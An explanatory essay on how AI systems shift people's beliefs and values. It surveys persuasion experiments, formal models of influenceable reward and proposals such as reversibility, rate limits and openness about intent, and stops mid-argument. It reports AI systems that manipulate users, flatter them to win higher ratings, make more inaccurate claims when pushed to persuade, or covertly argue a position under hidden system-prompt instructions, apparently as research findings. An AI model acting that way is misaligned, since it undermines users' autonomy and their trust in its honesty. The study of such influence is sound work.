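# Reversibility, Rate Limits and Openness as Conditions on AI Influence over Beliefs and Values

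## How AI systems change what people believe and value

Chatbots answer questions, draft letters, give advice and keep people company. Almost a billion people use general-purpose AI, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that drew on more than 100 experts. Some users come away from a conversation thinking differently about a news story, a policy or themselves. Researchers study how these changes happen, how large they are and which are acceptable. One group of proposals would allow AI influence only if the person can reverse the change, the change is slow, and whoever is behind it has disclosed the aim.

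### Beliefs, preferences and values

A belief is a view of how things are, such as the view that the number 12 bus usually runs late. A preference is a ranking of options, as when a commuter would rather cycle to work than take that bus. A value is a lasting view of what matters, such as the view that one shouldn't keep other people waiting. The three are connected, but some can change while others don't. If the city gives the bus its own lane, the commuter may drop the belief, and with it the preference, but keep the value.

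*Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes mental states that describe the world from those that concern how it ought to be. It defines a preference very broadly, as anything that makes a person like or dislike something, including emotional reactions and habits. Economists often use a narrower definition and infer preferences from people's choices. Formal models tend to use "preference" for values, passing wants and rankings alike. This looseness matters for interpreting evidence, because most experiments on AI influence ask people how far they agree with a policy, and the answers mix beliefs about what the policy would do with values about what is worth having. A ten-point shift in agreement could come entirely from learning a new fact.

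Influence is the difference between how a person's beliefs or values develop with an AI system and how they would have developed under a stated baseline, such as no AI system or a human tutor. Suppose a woman's support for a new tax rises from 40 to 52 on a hundred-point scale during a month of chatbot use, but would have risen to 45 without the chatbot because of the news. The chatbot's influence on her is the 7-point difference between 52 and 45. Nobody can observe what her support would have been without the chatbot, so experimenters randomly assign people to the AI system or the baseline and compare the group averages. This gives the average influence but not the influence on any one person.

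AI can also change how strongly people hold a belief without changing which side they take. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 people AI-written answers and comments like those that now appear in search engines and discussion forums. They distinguished a "belief switch", where a person changes sides, from a "belief shift", where the strength of their conviction changes. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes overall. Very confident answers still changed the strength of people's convictions but led fewer people to change sides, so counting only belief switches would have missed much of their effect.

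### Persuasion, by-products and plain information

The most obvious way an AI system can influence people is through deliberate persuasion, where someone sets the system up to move users towards a chosen view. This can be as simple as adding a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a chatbot, which users normally don't see. Bengio and colleagues report a common distinction between manipulation, which works without the person's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments that leave the person endorsing the new belief. They add that researchers disagree about the boundary between the two.

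Influence can also be a by-product, without anyone choosing the views people end up holding. Franklin and colleagues describe an older form of this in recommender systems, which select videos, songs or posts. These systems learn from what a user clicks and offer more of it. The user's habits then shape their tastes, which drive their next clicks. Chatbots can also influence people unintentionally because developers commonly train them using reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate sample answers and training makes the highly rated kinds more frequent. If raters like agreement and praise, chatbots learn to offer more of both, whether or not anybody wanted that. Bengio and colleagues warn that such training may reward models for manipulating users. They also cite several studies in which products optimised for engagement, including some companion apps, fostered psychological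 dependence or reinforced harmful beliefs.

AI systems also change beliefs by informing or teaching people. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 UK adults after the July 2024 general election and estimated that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. In a separate trial, 1,147 people researched topics such as immigration and climate change with either a chatbot or an ordinary search engine. Doing the research raised belief in true statements, lowered belief in false ones, and moved people somewhat towards progressive positions. These effects were practically the same with either tool. Researching a topic had an estimated effect of 0.26 on belief in true over false statements, and using a chatbot added 0.02, which was well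 within the margin of error.

That trial illustrates why researchers have to state the baseline. The chatbots influenced people's political views compared with doing no research, but not compared with an internet search. A regulator asking whether chatbots influence voters could therefore get either answer from the same data.

In a follow-up with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues instructed one model to be persuasive, or to back whatever the user already thought, and found no measurable difference in what people came to believe. Other teams have found much larger effects. The task may partly explain the contrast, since participants in this study had set out to look up facts.

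### How large the effects are

Bengio and colleagues conclude that in laboratory settings, AI systems are often at least as persuasive as people without special expertise. In one experiment on trivia questions, talking with an AI system changed people's beliefs by 17 percentage points, compared with 9 points for talking with another person. In another, three exchanges with a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 16.5 points. Outside the laboratory, Bengio and colleagues found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation was widespread or more effective than human manipulation.

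The best-known figures on political persuasion by AI come from *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which reported three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and rated the statement again. Across the conditions, agreement after the conversation was an average of 9.4 points higher than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

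Hackenburg and colleagues then looked at what made some versions more persuasive than others. Two widely feared factors had modest effects. Training a model with ten times more computing power added about 1.6 points, and giving the model information about the user added less than half a point. Training aimed at persuasion did more, at least for models whose weights anyone can download. The team built a second model that scored a dozen or more candidate replies at each turn and sent the user the one it rated most likely to persuade, which added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3. With this method, a small model that could run on a laptop matched or beat one of OpenAI's leading models of the previous year. Instructing a model to pack the conversation with facts and evidence also added about 2.3 points, compared with simply instructing it to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the user's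 moral outlook were less effective. With all these factors at their most persuasive settings, the estimated effect was 15.9 points, and 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed.

Those settings made the chatbots less accurate. They made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6, and fact-checking rated 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the experimenters told one model to use made-up information, it produced more false claims but was no more persuasive. The better guess is that the number of claims persuades people, and that pushing a model to make more claims leads to more errors.

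The number of claims probably also explains a later result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, while the AI systems moved it by about 13.9. But an AI system wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its lead over debaters who had since been coached. The share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no effect on whether participants felt their partner had made things up, so their judgment gave little protection against error. Five to ten months later, an effect that had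 started at 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. A short conversation with a chatbot raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The chatbot versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that gathered the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. So a chatbot can apparently get people to act without much changing what they believe or value, and a rule about beliefs and values would not cover that kind of influence.

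In all of these persuasion experiments, researchers recruited people for a conversation on a set topic. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary use by giving 3,160 US voters a general-purpose chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's position on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Opinion in that group moved by 0.034 standard deviations, which measure change against the normal spread of opinion. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no vote, the hidden campaign would have had an effect of about 1 percentage point and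 the single conversation 21.

Much of the gap comes from lack of opportunity. Four in ten people in the hidden-persuasion group never encountered the topic, even after Velez and colleagues added economic news and conversation prompts to bring it up. But lack of opportunity can't explain the whole gap, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more openings changed their views no more than the rest. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is probably a weak form of persuasion. Sentences that named basic income came to about 54 words per conversation in the hidden condition, compared with 212 in the open one.

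Chatbots are strong persuaders in sustained conversations about the issue in question, but such conversations are rare in everyday use. This is reassuring about covert persuasion on a particular policy, but less so about by-products of training such as a habit of flattery, which can appear in any conversation. None of these experiments measured how months of flattery affect a person's values.

### Which influence may an AI system exert?

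AI systems will influence people whether or not anyone intends it, so the practical question is which kinds of influence to allow. Forbidding any effect on beliefs and values would rule out propaganda, but also the conversations in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and the accurate answers about immigration. Permitting everything would leave people to protect themselves, which is hard for readers who can't tell a chatbot's true claims from its false ones. Formal models of changing preferences describe both problems more precisely.

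Three conditions would restrict AI influence over people's beliefs and values without banning it. Reversibility requires that a person can stop the influence and undo its effects without more hardship than they can bear. A rate limit caps how much a system may change someone's beliefs or values in a given time. Openness about intent requires telling the person that someone is trying to influence them, in which direction, and on whose behalf.

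Under these conditions, whether a change in someone's beliefs or values is legitimate depends on how it came about, not on whether the new view is right. Franklin and colleagues give one reason to consider the process separately, which is that people care how their preferences form as well as which ones they end up with. If a chatbot uses hidden pressure to steer someone out of a conspiracy theory, that person may still object to the method even though their new belief is truer. A change can also meet all three conditions and lead to a mistaken belief, if the person drifts into it slowly, knows who wanted them to hold it and is free to turn back at any point.

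## Why neither a ban nor general permission works

Developers train AI systems to score well, and the scores usually come from people's clicks, ratings or choices between two answers. These scores are a fair guide to what people want as long as the system doesn't change what they want. Once it does, the developer has to decide whether to count their earlier or later preferences.

Philosophers knew of this problem before AI made it practical. Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I* contrasts taking an umbrella on a walk with becoming a parent. The first choice depends on the chance of rain and how much the walker minds getting wet. But having a child may change what the parent values, and the old and new values may favour different choices. With AI, the system that changes a person's values may also score better as a result.

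### A model in which the person can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the puzzle mathematically. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a series of decisions. At each step the AI system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a reward function assigns a number to what happened. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

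In the standard version the reward function never changes. Carroll and colleagues instead make it depend on the person's "cognitive state", meaning everything in the person that affects how they would score an action, including values, beliefs and moods. The AI system's actions can change this state, and with it the reward function. Carroll and colleagues defend including more than values on practical grounds, since current methods for learning what people want don't cleanly separate a change of values from a change of belief or a passing appetite.

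The main example is Bob, who initially dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, an AI system can either show him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his original view. The original Bob scores doing nothing at +10 and the content at −100. The changed Bob scores the content at +100 and doing nothing at −100. Each version of Bob applies his scores to every step, including steps when he would hold the other view.

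Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, over a planning horizon of H steps, which is the number of steps whose scores it counts. If it shows him the content throughout, the first step costs 100, because the original Bob is still doing the scoring. Each of the other H − 1 steps earns 100. The total is −100 + 100(H − 1), or 100(H − 2), compared with 10H for doing nothing. Over two steps influence loses by 0 to 20. Over three it wins by 100 to 30, and the gap keeps growing. Over ten steps the totals are:

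| Who does the scoring | AI system does nothing | AI system always shows the content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob, for all ten steps | 100 | −1,000 |
| Changed Bob, for all ten steps | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Bob as he is at each step | 100 | 800 |

The original Bob's best policy is never to show the content, and the changed Bob's is always to show it. A mixed policy fully satisfies neither, because every step with the content loses 110 points by the original view and every step without it loses 200 by the changed one. Carroll and colleagues call such a case "normatively ambiguous", meaning that no policy is best by every view the person could come to hold.

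A developer who wants to train the system anyway has to choose whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing, which they call objectives.

| Objective | Whose scores count | What happens to Bob, starting from his original view |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as they are at each step | Sees the content, if the horizon is three steps or more |
| Final reward | The person as they are at the end | Sees the content |
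| Initial reward | The person as they were at the start | Left alone |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the AI system | Left alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the system may not alter how their views develop | Left alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the next step | Left alone |
| Privileged reward | One view that the designer has picked as correct | Depends on the designer's pick |
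| ParetoUD | Every view the person could come to hold, each with a veto | Left alone |

Under five of the eight objectives, the system leaves Bob alone, but those five do badly in other cases.

### What permission rewards

A respectable argument for general permission is that people are entitled to change their minds, and that an AI system serving whatever view they now hold isn't imposing anyone else's.

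Real-time reward applies this idea most directly, since the person living through each moment scores it. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks over time come close to using this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. As Bob's case shows, such a system can gain by changing the user into someone who gives higher scores.

Carroll and colleagues object that adding up scores from different versions of a person assumes the scores share a scale. A defender of the result relies on this assumption when arguing that the system may have done Bob a favour if the changed Bob really does get 100 from every step. Letting the original Bob give more extreme scores wouldn't help either. Over ten steps, he could block the influence by scoring the first step at −1,000, which would bring the total down to −100. But the changed Bob could then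 score each later step at +200 and bring the total back up to 800, and neither has any reason to stop escalating.

Final reward is appealing because people are often better judges of an experience once it is over. It also gives the system the most room to influence people, because their earlier objections no longer count. One step is enough with Bob, because after he changes he scores the content at +100, while doing nothing would have earned only +10.

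In a more ordinary example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. For an assistant trained to maximise her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about health might work better than holding her to the diet. She would end up eating fast food and feeling fine about it, though this outcome would have horrified her when she made the request. Training chatbots on people's ratings is similar, because people rate an answer after seeing it, and flattery or a well-hidden mistake can raise the rating.

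Initial reward can keep Bob from changing his mind, although it looks safer because the system serves only his original preferences. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developers recorded those preferences, the system keeps showing him conspiracy content and pulls him back if he drifts out of the belief. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking him again periodically may not help, because if the system has kept him in the belief, he will probably ask for more of the same. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned its aims from a patient who approved of his own unhealthy thinking would keep encouraging it, even if he would otherwise have come to question it.

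Optimizing for a person's initial reward can also turn them against the values they started with. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His AI assistant motivates him to become one, and he finds that he hates the life. The assistant keeps him at it because its objective counts only his original ambition, even though Derek now scores each further step at −10.

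### Planning fewer steps ahead

In Bob's case, influence produces a net gain only from the third step on, so developers might try permitting everything and making AI systems plan over fewer steps. Carroll and colleagues found that this shorter horizon helps in two ways. A system can't learn a form of influence that takes more steps than its horizon covers, and some influence it could exert no longer has time to produce a net gain.

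But a system with a short horizon also ignores the later harm its influence does. Clickbait earns more clicks now but leaves users disillusioned, so they get less from the service afterwards. A system that optimizes only for the next step serves clickbait to every user who isn't yet disillusioned, while one with a longer horizon has a reason not to. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

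Longer horizons bring back Bob's problem. Carroll and colleagues considered cases with two possible views, where the person can't return to the first after moving to the second. They proved that if the long-run average score after the move is higher than the best average available without it, real-time reward favours influence once the horizon is long enough.

Planning horizons of intermediate length aren't reliably safe either. In one constructed case, doing nothing earns 1 point a step, while influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by a point each step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. To choose a horizon that avoids influence, a developer would have to know the losses and gains from each kind in advance, and one system may be capable of many kinds. A short horizon also makes a system less useful,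 since teaching someone a difficult idea takes planning too.

### What a ban forbids

If every choice of which views AI should promote causes problems, the obvious alternative is to ban AI from influencing people's views. A ban seems to spare regulators from judging anyone's values. Carroll and colleagues point out that companies build these systems under economic pressures that often conflict with users' well-being, and a ban also guards against that.

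Constrained real-time reward is the strictest ban in the model. The system may maximize real-time reward, but only through policies under which the person's views develop exactly as they would have without the system. Inaction is the only policy that meets this condition in Bob's case and in most of the other examples.

A ban on AI influence over beliefs and values would rule out beneficial changes as well as harmful ones. People use AI teaching assistants and therapy chatbots because they want to think differently afterwards. A ban would also prevent an AI system from intervening when a friend is about to recruit a user into a conspiracy theory.

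A ban also presupposes that an AI system can avoid influencing people. Kanwal and Tran (2026) deny this in *Constructive Alignment*. They cite a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people view a medical treatment more favorably when told the chance of survival than when told the chance of death, even though the two figures convey the same information. A chatbot asked about the treatment has to describe it somehow. Even if it gives both figures, it has to put one first, and order also affects people's answers. Kanwal and Tran conclude that influence on preferences is "neither bad nor avoidable".

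Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced someone by comparing it with a baseline policy of inaction. They concede that inaction can be hard to define, since a recommender system has to recommend something. In their clickbait example, they treated showing ordinary news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by users' votes would show it by default, but they called this choice somewhat arbitrary.

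None of this rules out narrower prohibitions, such as a law that forbids hidden persuasion but tolerates the effects of ordinary answers. Such a law would be closer to a condition than to a ban, because it would restrict how AI influences people without forbidding all influence.

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, is less strict than a ban on all influence. It allows influence if every version of the person that the system could bring about scores the policy at least as high as inaction. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it can't improve for any version without making it worse for another. The first requirement is called "unambiguous desirability" and the second is Pareto efficiency, and the proposal's name combines the two.

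The rule still leaves only inaction for Bob. The original Bob scores each showing of the content 110 points lower than doing nothing, so he vetoes it. The changed Bob scores ten steps of inaction at −1,000, but he can't veto inaction, because inaction is the benchmark.

Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. The objection is a little harsh, since the rule selects a better policy whenever all versions of the person agree on one. But when influence is controversial, it is largely because the person would judge it differently before and after.

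Agreement isn't always reassuring either, because every version of a person can accept a policy that makes them more anxious. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and would like to drink two, but he always falls one short of his target. An AI system can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. This policy passes because every version of Charlie scores it at least as high as inaction. Yet Charlie, now worried and still short of his target, scores his situation at −5, down from −1. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is implausible and mark the outcome as hard to assess.

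A final example is a problem for both a ban and general permission. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Bob's scores are exactly the same. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but any objective based only on the scores must treat the two cases the same way. A ban would stop the trainer from nudging Diana, while maximising real-time reward would lead the recommender to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

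Perhaps the trainer should leave Diana alone, since she may have good reasons for wanting some peace. But anyone who thinks the two cases differ has to explain the difference by something other than the scores. Carroll and colleagues note that people in their model can score actions but can't explicitly score the change from one view to another. This seems important because it leaves no room for objections to how a change came about.

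### Ammann's value change problem

Nora Ammann's *1. Premise one* (2023) defends part of the argument in the essay series *The Value Change Problem* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor prevent legitimate ones. The argument rests on three premises: human values are malleable, some changes in them are legitimate and others aren't, and AI systems can affect how values change.

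In support of the first, Ammann distinguishes three kinds of change. People replace values, as when someone comes to care about animals and gives up meat. They add new ones, such as compassion alongside courage. And they refine the ones they have. For example, a woman who thought honesty meant not saying false things may come to think that it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

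Ammann's central argument is that people have limited minds and live in a world that keeps surprising them, so they sometimes meet situations they have never considered. They can't already have a settled view of how much those situations matter, and forming one changes their values.

Ammann uses the example of a child who hates violence to answer a possible objection, that a person's later view was there all along. The child may grow up to be a pacifist, or to favour a state strong enough to keep the peace. If experience decides which, the child's adult values weren't fixed in advance.

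Another objection is that only shallow values change, and that they change to serve deeper ones that don't. Someone who wants a yellow box because it contains chocolates will stop wanting it if they learn it is empty, but they will still love chocolate. A reader of the series argued that a person's ultimate values are by definition the ones they wouldn't want changed, and that everything else is a means to them, but granted that real people confuse ultimate values with means. The dispute may matter less for AI influence than it seems, because a chatbot that falsely convinced someone the box was empty would have wronged them even if they loved chocolate as much as before.

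The second premise concerns legitimacy. Ammann describes two people who come to love jazz. Jazz bores Daniel, but he suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses coercive persuasion and drugs to make its members love it. Both end up with the same value, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she came to hold it.

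Ammann's test for legitimate influence is self-determination, which depends on how far the person directs the change and whether they can still slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, while the cult's methods weakened Elsa's ability to leave. Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system keeps suggesting videos about it. Finley never set out to like jazz, and the platform may have weakened Finley's habit of stopping to think, but there was no coercion. Ammann considers this case partly legitimate, and most influence by chatbots is probably similar.

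Ammann offers the test as a starting point, and readers have pointed out several gaps in it. One observed that people take on the values of every new social group they join, mostly without deciding to, and that nobody minds. Applied strictly, the test would rule out much of ordinary life. The same reader raised the case of antidepressants, which can change what a person cares about by acting directly on the brain. Voluntary use seems to make that acceptable, but not if the drug unexpectedly causes schizophrenia. A patient in that situation would have chosen freely without knowing what the choice involved, so self-determination must require some understanding of what is coming.

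Another reader questioned the requirement that people be able to change course, comparing some good changes to a hanging bridge where stopping halfway is dangerous. Ammann acknowledged that this objection was strong and accepted that a legitimacy test will sometimes block changes that would have turned out well. For instance, it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. Ammann still thought it safer to keep the test than to give it up. Any rule that requires a way back will have the same drawback.

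The third premise is that AI systems can affect how people's values change. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) provides some direct evidence. It reports that interacting with language models shifted people's value priorities towards a personal focus, though only temporarily. Most persuasion experiments instead measure agreement with policies, which is further from values.

Ammann is mainly concerned with mechanisms. A system scored on how well it predicts what people want can raise its score by making them easier to predict. For example, an assistant might narrow someone's taste in food until they always order a burger and fries. A reader objected that today's recommender systems mostly plan one step ahead, so they are under little pressure to make people more predictable, and that clickbait may even make people less predictable. Ammann agreed that the pressure comes partly from the business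 around the system.

The risk that AI will prevent legitimate change gets less attention, but it is the part of the argument that counts against a ban. Ammann argues that once people write their values down as a measure, they tend to stop noticing whatever the measure leaves out, as students and teachers do when they care only about average grades. An AI system that pursues the measure more efficiently makes this worse. If a man asks an assistant for a new hobby and it works only from his existing tastes, he may never find a hobby that would have changed them. This is close to the lock-in that Carroll and colleagues describe, though Ammann reaches it without a formal model. An assistant could cause it while complying with a rule against changing anyone's values.

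### What a workable condition must do

Regulators can't observe self-determination directly, and they can't wait for philosophers to agree whether the original or the changed Bob should decide. A usable condition must be one an inspector can check without first settling which values are right. The same check should work for the conspiracy content and the exercise nudges, whatever the inspector thinks of either.

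*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, gives raters a rubric for recognising conversations in which an AI system has distorted someone's value judgments. A user who reflects on the system's perspective, takes it in thoughtfully and feels that the new view is authentically theirs counts as having learned something, even if they have changed position. Regretting an action because it turned out badly doesn't count as distortion, and neither does confusion about values if it started elsewhere. Raters can apply these criteria without deciding whether the new view is correct.

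The weak point is the user's own sense of authenticity, because the changed Bob would probably say that his new beliefs were authentically his. Kanwal and Tran run into the same difficulty. They would let AI systems influence people within limits, one of which is that the person shouldn't look back on everything that happened with much dissatisfaction. But they measure dissatisfaction from the person's final view, as in final reward, and the changed Bob has no complaints. They add further limits, including one on how much conflict a system may create between a person's immediate wants and longer-term values. A condition needs some evidence besides the approval of the person the system has already changed. It also has to allow useful systems, or it amounts to a ban.

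To apply the conditions of reversibility, a rate limit and openness about intent, an inspector would check whether Bob can stop the content and recover his earlier outlook, how far his views moved in a month, and whether anyone told him what the system was for. The answers may distinguish him from Diana even though their scores don't. In Carroll and colleagues' model, Bob returns to his original view as soon as the system stops, just as Diana goes back to being tired. But a real Bob might by then have fallen out with his old friends and made new ones who share his theories, and switching off the recommendations wouldn't undo that.

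## What it means for a change of mind to be reversible

Whether Bob's change of mind was reversible depends on what the word means, and people use it for at least four things:

- The person can stop the influence.
- Its effects fade once it stops.
- The person, or someone helping them, can undo the effects.
- The person can still reconsider, even if the old view never returns.

An influence can have some of these features and lack others. A tune stuck in someone's head fades within a day or two, but the person can do little to make it fade faster. A tattoo doesn't wear off, but a clinic can remove most of it. Someone who emigrates may reconsider the move every year and never go back.

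Reversibility also depends on how hard it is to go back. A person can leave a political party by sending an email, while someone who leaves a strict religious community may lose touch with their whole family. Both are free to go, but many people couldn't bear that loss. Going back may also take anywhere from an afternoon to ten years, and it may become impossible if the person waits too long.

### The dispute over deep brain stimulation

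Medical ethicists have debated reversibility in the case of deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons place electrodes in the brain and a device sends current through them. Doctors use it widely for Parkinson's disease and have tried it on patients with depression, anorexia or obsessive-compulsive disorder when other treatments failed. An alternative, lesioning, destroys a small area of brain tissue. Both can change a patient's moods and values as well as their symptoms. Supporters of stimulation often call it the better choice because doctors can switch it off.

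In *No going back?*, Pugh (2019) separates the descriptive claim that stimulation has reversible effects from the evaluative claim that these effects make it morally preferable to lesioning, all else being equal. Pugh also distinguishes two senses of "reversible". A change is reversible "simpliciter" if it isn't permanent. It is reversible in a "full-blooded" sense only if someone also has some control over whether and when it ends.

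An effect can be temporary without anyone being able to reverse it. In *Reversibility, Colds, and Neurosurgery*, Pugh imagines a friend assuring someone in bed with a headache and a temperature that the effects of the cold are entirely reversible. The friend is right that the cold will pass, but the patient wants to feel better now, and nobody can make that happen. Many effects of brain stimulation are reversible in a stronger sense, because they depend on an electric current that someone can switch off.

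Critics have good evidence that some effects of deep brain stimulation aren't reversible. Pugh discusses a paper in which Devan Stahl and colleagues argue that inserting the electrodes can irreparably damage brain tissue, so psychiatric stimulation should have the same legal safeguards as other psychosurgery. Two patients who received stimulation for chronic pain developed epilepsy. Diana Ruge and colleagues studied patients with movement disorders after more than four and a half years of stimulation and found that some of the benefit remained once the current was off, perhaps because the brain had reorganised itself. Jennifer Mundale adds that doctors have too little long-term evidence to know how reversible the treatment is.

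Reports on deep brain stimulation for dystonia, a disorder that makes muscles contract involuntarily, suggest that its effects can become less reversible with time. According to *Longterm Improvement After Cessation of Chronic Deep Brain Stimulation in Acquired Dystonia*, symptoms may return rapidly if stimulation stops in the first years, but the benefit may last if stimulation stops after long-term treatment. *Long-Term Clinical Outcome of Internal Globus Pallidus Deep Brain Stimulation for Dystonia* describes five patients who stayed better after stopping. They had typically had the implant for over six years and were typically followed for 18 months after stopping. Doctors ended the treatment in four of the five because the patients had been doing well for a long time, so we can't infer from these cases how often the benefit lasts.

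Pugh accepts that stimulation isn't fully reversible and that its supporters have spoken too loosely. But he thinks the critics have answered only the descriptive claim. Minor surgery leaves a permanent scar and an amputation permanently removes a limb, but we don't treat the two as equally serious. To defeat the evaluative claim, critics would have to show that the lasting effects of stimulation matter about as much as those of lesioning. The lasting effect that Ruge and colleagues found was a benefit, and it took years to develop, during which patients could get used to the treatment or stop it. Pugh grants that the lack of long-term data limits this reply.

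### Why control over the way back matters

Well-being alone doesn't settle whether reversibility is an advantage, because permanence makes harms worse and benefits better. If a lesion worked as well as stimulation, the patient would get the same relief without maintaining an implanted device for years.

Pugh thinks patient autonomy, a person's ability to direct their own life, gives stronger support. Patients who choose stimulation over lesioning can keep deciding as they learn how it affects them, instead of deciding only once. They can also act on preferences that depend on the outcome. A patient may accept a 10% risk of a side effect but be unwilling to live with it if it happens, and they can act on both preferences only if they can stop the treatment.

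Pugh's third reason concerns what the philosopher Laurie Paul calls a transformative experience, one that is radically new to a person and changes them fundamentally. People can't know beforehand what such an experience will be like, so it is unclear how they could give informed consent to it. A reversible treatment lets them find out without committing permanently.

A Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease faced an extreme version of this choice. Brain stimulation restored much of his movement but made him manic and mentally incompetent. Without it he could think clearly but was severely disabled. He could live in a nursing home without stimulation or on a psychiatric ward with it. His mania ended when the stimulation was turned off, so he could decide for himself while competent, having experienced both conditions. He chose to continue the stimulation and live on the ward.

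Patients who can switch off deep brain stimulation may not be able to judge clearly whether to do so. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) compare stimulation with drugs in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*. A drug wears off, and the patient chooses, if only by habit, whether to take the next dose, often when the effects of the previous one are weak or absent. Stimulation continues until someone decides to stop it, and if the patient makes that decision while it is on, any changes in their personality may affect the decision. Meier and D'Sa (2025) argue in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* that doctors should use the reversibility of stimulation to obtain more authentic treatment preferences from patients.

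### A chatbot that changed someone's politics

Suppose Martin opposes rent control, discusses housing with a chatbot most evenings for a month, and comes to support it. He can stop the influence tonight by deleting the app, but he will still support rent control tomorrow. In this respect persuasion is more like lesioning than stimulation, because the effect doesn't depend on continuing the treatment. Unlike the Dutch patient, Martin also has no "off" condition in which to compare his two outlooks.

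Martin's new view may fade without further conversations. How quickly it fades seems to depend on what has changed. *Deflecting the Value Compass* describes shifts in value priorities that passed quickly, while *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes shifts in moral judgment that persisted for 14 days. But Martin can't control this fading. If there is a referendum on rents next week, the chatbot's effect could still influence his vote, even if it would wear off by the spring.

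Actively undoing the change can be hard. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set out three requirements for exactly restoring something an AI agent has altered on a computer. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the altered version.

Martin would probably fail all three. A survey might record that he rated rent control at 30 out of 100, but not his reasons or how much they mattered to him. He can't restore the old view by deciding to, since people don't generally believe things at will. His friends may also have already heard the new one. He can still seek out the arguments on the other side and check the chatbot's claims, which might bring him to something close to his earlier opinion. Waghmare and Sufi would call a comparable computer action "compensable"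 rather than "restorable", meaning that a known further step leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost.

Classifying actions this way is difficult even for software. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings with AI assistance, only 75 of the approved ratings matched the drafts. Some disagreements were about whether outsiders might have noticed the action and who could reverse it. A regulator classifying changes of mind would face the same questions with much poorer records.

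Martin can still reconsider if he understands the case against his new view, can find people who disagree with it, and won't suffer much for agreeing with them. This is the only one of the four senses of reversibility that suits ordinary learning. If the chatbot taught him something true about rents in Berlin, there is no good reason to make him forget it, just as a maths tutor shouldn't have to offer to make pupils forget what they learned. But the ability to reconsider is also the hardest to inspect. An auditor can test whether a delete button works, but it is much less obvious how to tell whether a man has thought about the other side and rejected it or can no longer take it seriously.

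### The argument for asking less of reversible influence

The argument for treating reversible influence more leniently has two premises and a conclusion:

1. When an AI system changes what someone believes or values, nobody can be sure in advance that the change is good.
2. A bad change costs less if someone undoes it than if it lasts.
3. So reversible influence needs less justification than irreversible influence that is otherwise the same.

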